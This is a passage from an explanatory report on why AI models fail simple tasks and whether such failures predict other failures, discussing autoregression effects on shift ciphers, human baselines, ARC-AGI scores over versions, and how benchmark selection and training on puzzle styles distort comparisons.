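Rojas points out that the overall scores still depend on how much computation a model uses to reason about each answer, so the ranking could change if companies adjust their settings.

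### People on the same questions

Human raters answered 90.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent, higher than the average rater. At least three of four raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly. If the 90.8 percent refers to those seeds, the raters gave 494 correct answers out of 544, and 50 of the 136 seeds had one wrong answer each.

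This makes the exam look less trivial than its name suggests, but it still fits the definition of a simple failure because most people got each seed right. The human average is somewhat inflated, because the requirement of three correct raters removed any seed that two of them had missed. The models' average is biased downward, because a seed stayed in only if a model had failed it.

The comparison covers accuracy but not consistency. If people make careless mistakes that they wouldn't repeat, they would also do much worse if they needed 16 correct answers in a row. To test this, the same people would have to answer every variant several times, preferably without remembering their earlier answers. The averages also don't show whether people and models miss the same questions. If a question is hard for both, the picture may be unclear. A question that every person answers correctly and a model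 often misses is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

### Whether the ability is there

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The top five models' drop from 100 to 85.8 percent seems to support inconsistent use, but how strongly depends on what the 100 percent means.

Faisal describes the easier measure as solving a family at least once. This could mean answering each of its four prompts correctly at least once, which would be good evidence of ability, or giving at least one correct answer among all 16, which would prove little. A model guessing at random between five numbers would do the latter 97 percent of the time. The weakest model's results fit the second reading better, because it seems to have solved nearly 99 percent of the families at least once but gave 16 correct answers for only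 18.6 percent.

Under the lenient reading, Astra's errors could come almost entirely from about a dozen prompts that it missed on all six attempts. Kelly and colleagues would still call this inconsistency, because they count cases where a model solves one task and fails a closely related one. But it would suggest a different internal fault. A model that always misses one picture and always solves its three variants has the general ability, but its image encoder may have lost a detail of that picture.

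The chance of a lucky answer also depends on the question. Someone guessing the number of mugs from five possibilities would have a 59 percent chance of being right at least once in four attempts. For the neon sign, which has five letters and six plausible colours for each, a single guess would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of being right. One correct answer about the sign is therefore much stronger evidence of ability than one correct answer about the mugs.

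Taking the most common of several answers would help separate occasional slips from stable errors. If a model answers "four" to the mug question 70 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, "four" will win a majority about 84 percent of the time with five answers and about 95 percent of the time with 15. If the model usually answers "five", taking the most common answer will make it wrong more consistently. Making the model always choose its most probable next token also makes its answers more repeatable, whether or not they are right.

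Neither method can distinguish a blurred count from a faulty readout, because "four" could be the most common answer in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to probe the model's activations during correct and incorrect attempts at the same picture. The image encoder normally gives the same output each time, so differences between attempts would arise in the language model.

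## Whether simple failures predict other failures

A model's error on an easy question might predict that the next generation of models will make the same error, that the error will turn up in larger tasks (such as an inventory that involves counting), or that the model will be weak at tasks that look unrelated. Evidence about one of these predictions is little help in judging the others. For example, the best ClockBench score more than tripled in a year, so a failure to read clocks was a poor guide to later models. The improvement doesn't show whether the weakness affected other tasks in the meantime.

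### Errors that the training objective predicts

The strongest evidence that one weakness can affect many dissimilar tasks comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which started with how models learn rather than with a list of known errors. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of text from the internet, a method called autoregression. The researchers therefore predicted that, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text and when the task is rare in the training data.

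Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". A model that decodes a message $x$ has to find the text $y$ with the highest

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Here $P(x \mid y)$ measures how well the text fits the coded message, and $P(y)$ is how likely that text is in general. Only one text fits exactly, so $P(y)$ shouldn't matter, but a neural network's estimate of the fit is rough. Suppose it estimates that the correct word fits three times as well as a similar wrong one, but the wrong word is ten times as likely in ordinary text. The product of the two probabilities is then higher for the wrong word, by ten to three.

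To test this, the researchers used three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from a news site, the second replaced some of their words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the third shuffled the words of the second. When each letter was shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the news sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. In one sentence from the second set, it decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

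The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions of five tasks.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual ending | 39% | Invented ending | 13% |
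| Multiply and add | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar made-up formula | 0% |

On the cipher task, GPT-4 scored above 3 percent only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text. Difficulty can't explain this, because GPT-4 scored 76 percent on a shift of 3, and a shift of 2 requires less counting. As a control, GPT-4 also sorted numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. It scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending.

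Tokenization is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words that its tokenizer encodes as single tokens. It is unclear why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents than the web sample.

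They chose tasks on which they expected errors, so the scores don't measure how often GPT-4 fails in general. They claim that a model will do worse on the rare version of a task than on the common one, not that it can't do the rare version at all.

That claim also held for a model trained very differently, though the effects were smaller. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason before answering. The preview model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

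The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly closed on the original tests, but it reopened when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by giving o1 lists to sort in which every word began with "i". In other tests, the gap appeared in the number of reasoning tokens rather than in accuracy. o1 got all the first-letter acronyms and 99.9 percent of the second-letter ones right, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

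Written reasoning doesn't remove the influence of probability because the model also produces its reasoning by predicting text. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode shift ciphers step by step. These ciphers move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if the models made small counting errors. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, the most familiar shift, even though it requires the most counting when a model can count in either direction.

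The same account fits several failures outside these experiments, such as answering that a five-legged dog has four legs, or answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. It fits the miscounted lists less well. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 10, 12 and 14 more often than 11 and 13, but it never gave the right answer for lists of 15, although 15 is also a common number in text. The o1 preview dates from September 2024, so its results don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

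### An easy move that fails only on its own

The training data can also explain a failure. For example, Bhatia's network solves scrambled 15-puzzles but fails when the starting board is one move from completion. The network reads the starting board and then writes one move after another until the tiles are in order, so every complete solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards, so it nearly always made the last move correctly when it started from a scrambled board.

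The model also failed when the starting board was already in order and it only had to stop, even though it does this at the end of every long solution. The cause is clear because Bhatia created the training data. Each of the million solutions ended with easy boards, but almost none began with one. Anyone who knew how Bhatia chose the boards could have predicted the weakness without examining the network's internals. Outsiders can rarely make such predictions about a commercial model because they don't know what data it was trained on.

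This example also counts against the idea that a simple failure must show up in larger tasks. Someone who tested the network only on nearly finished boards would wrongly conclude that it could never finish a puzzle.

Whether an error damages a larger task depends on how often the task requires the weak operation, whether the model has another way to do it, and whether it notices the mistake. Suppose a task requires an operation $n$ times, the model gets it wrong with probability $e$ each time, and it catches a share $c$ of its errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

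$$1-\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

If a model performs 20 operations with a 2 percent error rate on each, the chance of at least one uncorrected error is 33 percent if it corrects none of its errors and 4 percent if it corrects 90 percent of them.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one of its author's favourite school mathematics questions, but that such questions are increasingly hard to find. The author suspects that they have limited practical relevance, because AI systems will be better at catching their own mistakes in longer tasks.

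This is a judgment rather than a measured result, and it seems more plausible for text than for pictures. In Vo and colleagues' tests with altered pictures, asking models to double-check their answers barely helped. If a model counts four legs again when it rechecks the same picture, it won't correct its answer.

Epoch AI also tested models on a practical task. Its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40 percent, while people can probably do the whole task in well under half an hour. The task requires matching shapes in a photograph to shapes in a drawing, so weaknesses like those in the simpler picture tests may well contribute, but the experiment doesn't show at what stage the models went wrong.

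Models can sometimes avoid an operation they do badly. A model that miscounts letters can count them with code, and one that can't draw an accurate figure may still solve the geometry problem with algebra. Robots have fewer ways to work around a misunderstood instruction, and the resulting failures are easiest to see in robots. The robot model π0.5 followed ordinary instructions well in simulation but failed almost every negated one.

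There seem to be few well-documented cases of a deployed system failing at real work because of an error in counting, geometry or negation. Users have posted many wrong letter counts from ChatGPT, but these don't show that miscounting made a larger task fail. The system that read a patient's clock drawing as 4:00 instead of 12:20 comes closer, because such an error could affect a medical assessment. The evidence on robots and gauges comes from experiments rather than deployed systems.

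The scarcity of cases is only weak evidence that these failures are harmless. Incident reports usually describe the result, such as an order for the wrong quantity, and not the operation inside the model that caused it. Users may also have learned not to rely on models for these tasks. If so, the harm is that people still do this work themselves, which no incident database would include.

### Human difficulty and unrelated tasks

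People expect a model that solves hard problems to solve easy ones too. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave several families of models questions that varied in how difficult people find them. The models also did better on the questions that people find easy, so a question's difficulty for people predicts model errors on average.

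But the models made errors at every level of difficulty, however large they were. Earlier models often avoided a question, while larger models with more training in following instructions gave a plausible wrong answer much more often. The paper calls the larger models less reliable because of these wrong answers, not because they answered fewer questions correctly. The models predate today's reasoning systems, but newer results on Humanity's First Exam fit the pattern, since even the best model failed some questions that most people get right.

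Later work replaced human difficulty with a more detailed description of each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and other colleagues, defines 18 scales for what a question demands, including different kinds of reasoning and knowledge. An automated system rated questions from 63 tasks on these scales. A predictor then used the ratings and the results of 15 language models to estimate whether a given model would answer a question correctly. It did better than predictors that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it.

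This approach could reveal links between tasks that look unrelated, because tasks with the same demands should tend to have the same failures. But it will probably predict broad weaknesses better than failures on simple tasks. For example, deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash requires little knowledge and only a short chain of reasoning, so rating the task by its demands would suggest that a strong model should get it right.

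Song and colleagues call the failures they trace to the architecture fundamental, and expect them to appear across a broad range of tasks. One of their examples is weak inhibitory control, where models fail to suppress a habitual response and stick to learned patterns after the context has changed. This would cover the failures on the altered puzzles, the forbidden words and the five-legged animals.

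The grouping is plausible, but it is based on similar errors, which can have different causes. The adjustment that corrected some of the Qwen models' errors on odd-length lists had little effect on Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. The gap Garcia found between the internal count and the answer did not appear on MMLU and GSM8K.

These failures haven't improved together, which suggests that they don't all have a single cause. GPT-5 counted chess pieces in altered pictures far better than earlier models, but it got nearly all the altered animals wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 handled "not" perfectly in formal rules but often repeated its original answer when a factual sentence was negated.

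A better test would be to give many models several of these tasks and check whether models that do badly on one also do badly on the others, after adjusting for general ability. Stronger models tend to do better on most tasks, so without that adjustment almost any two tasks would appear linked.

### ARC-AGI as a forecast

The best-known attempt to learn about AI progress from easy tasks is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2.

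ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A model has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The games avoid language, numbers and cultural symbols, so that knowledge of the world gives little advantage.

The table's early results come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), and its latest results come from the foundation's leaderboard, *Results*.

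| Version | Released | Early result | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (leading models at release) | 100% |

Each time models have made progress on one version, the foundation has made another that they find harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027 and will focus on inventing new ideas.

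This practice follows from how the foundation defines its goal. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived as long as anyone can find problems that people can solve and AI can't. Under this definition, a simple failure is evidence about AI as a whole even if it affects no practical task, but the definition doesn't imply that the failure will last.

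The foundation's paper also credits ARC-AGI with "predictive power". Ever larger language models failed to solve ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to do so. The paper argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of this new kind of reasoning. ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's competition, also says the benchmark "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024.

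ARC-AGI's makers predicted that enlarging models that answer directly would not be enough, and such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The rest of their claim is closer to detection than prediction. A test that registers an advance when it happens is useful, but it can't be used to predict when the advance will come or what else it will bring. The foundation also links progress on the puzzles to the success of AI coding tools. The two happened at about the same time, but many abilities improved rapidly in that period, so the timing can't show that the puzzles measured whatever made the coding tools work.

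The makers' expectations about what would remain hard were less accurate. When the foundation first previewed ARC-AGI-3, Kamradt reported that no AI had completed any level in its internal tests. Before the release, the foundation expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people even after they learned to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

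### Low scores from a forgetful set-up

Some of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from how the foundation ran the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record of moves grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest ones.

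When OpenAI ran the public games with the reasoning retained and summaries replacing the deleted moves, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation later confirmed that such settings matter and began reporting results both ways. The table shows scores on the foundation's non-public games. In the middle column, a model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the last column, it also retained its private reasoning. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

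| Model | Notes only | Private reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The set-up can't explain all of the early failure, because scores also rose steeply with notes only. Among OpenAI's models, a score near zero correctly predicted a low score for the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for GPT-6 Astra two months later.

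ARC-AGI-3 scores also predicted performance on other kinds of tasks poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8 percent on the games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on them but still failed about one in thirteen question families in Humanity's First Exam. One likely reason is that most errors on that exam were errors of visual perception, which the games don't test. Models receive each frame of a game as text, so they need to explore and plan but not see.

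### Selected questions and published failures

Most tests of simple failures contain questions that some model has already failed, which distorts comparisons between generations. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of 1,000 easy questions correctly and make their errors independently. A researcher builds a test from the 100 questions that the older model missed. The older model scores zero on this test and the newer one scores about 90 percent, although they are equally accurate on the full set. If the newer model instead misses most of the 100 questions, the two share a weakness, which is much better evidence that the failure will recur.

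Chance has a similar effect within a single model. If a model has a 3 percent chance of missing each easy question, it will miss about 30 of 1,000. If it is asked those 30 again, it will miss about one. A screenshot of a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would repeat it, so failures collected from social media need repeated trials before they can be used to predict other failures.

Publicity about a failure then changes what later models learn. Models improved on the "strawberry" question before they improved on "cranberry", and something similar may have happened on a larger scale with ARC-AGI. When the ARC Prize foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included many such puzzles and that this probably helped, but it can't determine how much it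 helped or whether Google included them deliberately.

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't fully prevent this. The foundation's paper describes how a company could have a model write new puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions by program, then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training data would include so many puzzles in that style that few of the secret ones would differ much from them. The paper recommends that secret tasks differ in kind from the public ones.

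The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that ARC-AGI fell the way benchmarks usually do, because companies optimise for a score once it brings prizes and publicity. On this view, the results on ARC-AGI showed that labs can build specialised puzzle solvers, but the models still fail at other basic tasks.

However, training on the style of a test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, based on an open model, that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It ran on a few graphics processors without internet access, and Frieder did not train it on the test games. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the system wrote programs and tested them. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tried short series of actions and recorded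 in files which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. These tools and memory made up for abilities that the model might not have had in a single pass.

Similar progress has taken AI systems past other supposed limits. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. A year later, Faisal reports, four teams scored above 85 percent and the best reached 91.25 percent, with systems that also had to run offline.

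These effects weaken predictions based on a list of failures more than predictions based on a cause. McCoy and colleagues compared two versions of the same task, such as sorting a list forwards and backwards, and predicted which would be harder. Picking tasks on which GPT-4 does badly lowers both scores but doesn't determine which will be lower. A company can still train away a particular gap, as may have happened with second-letter acronyms, but researchers can then look for another pair of tasks, one common and one rare, that no company has had a reason to train on.
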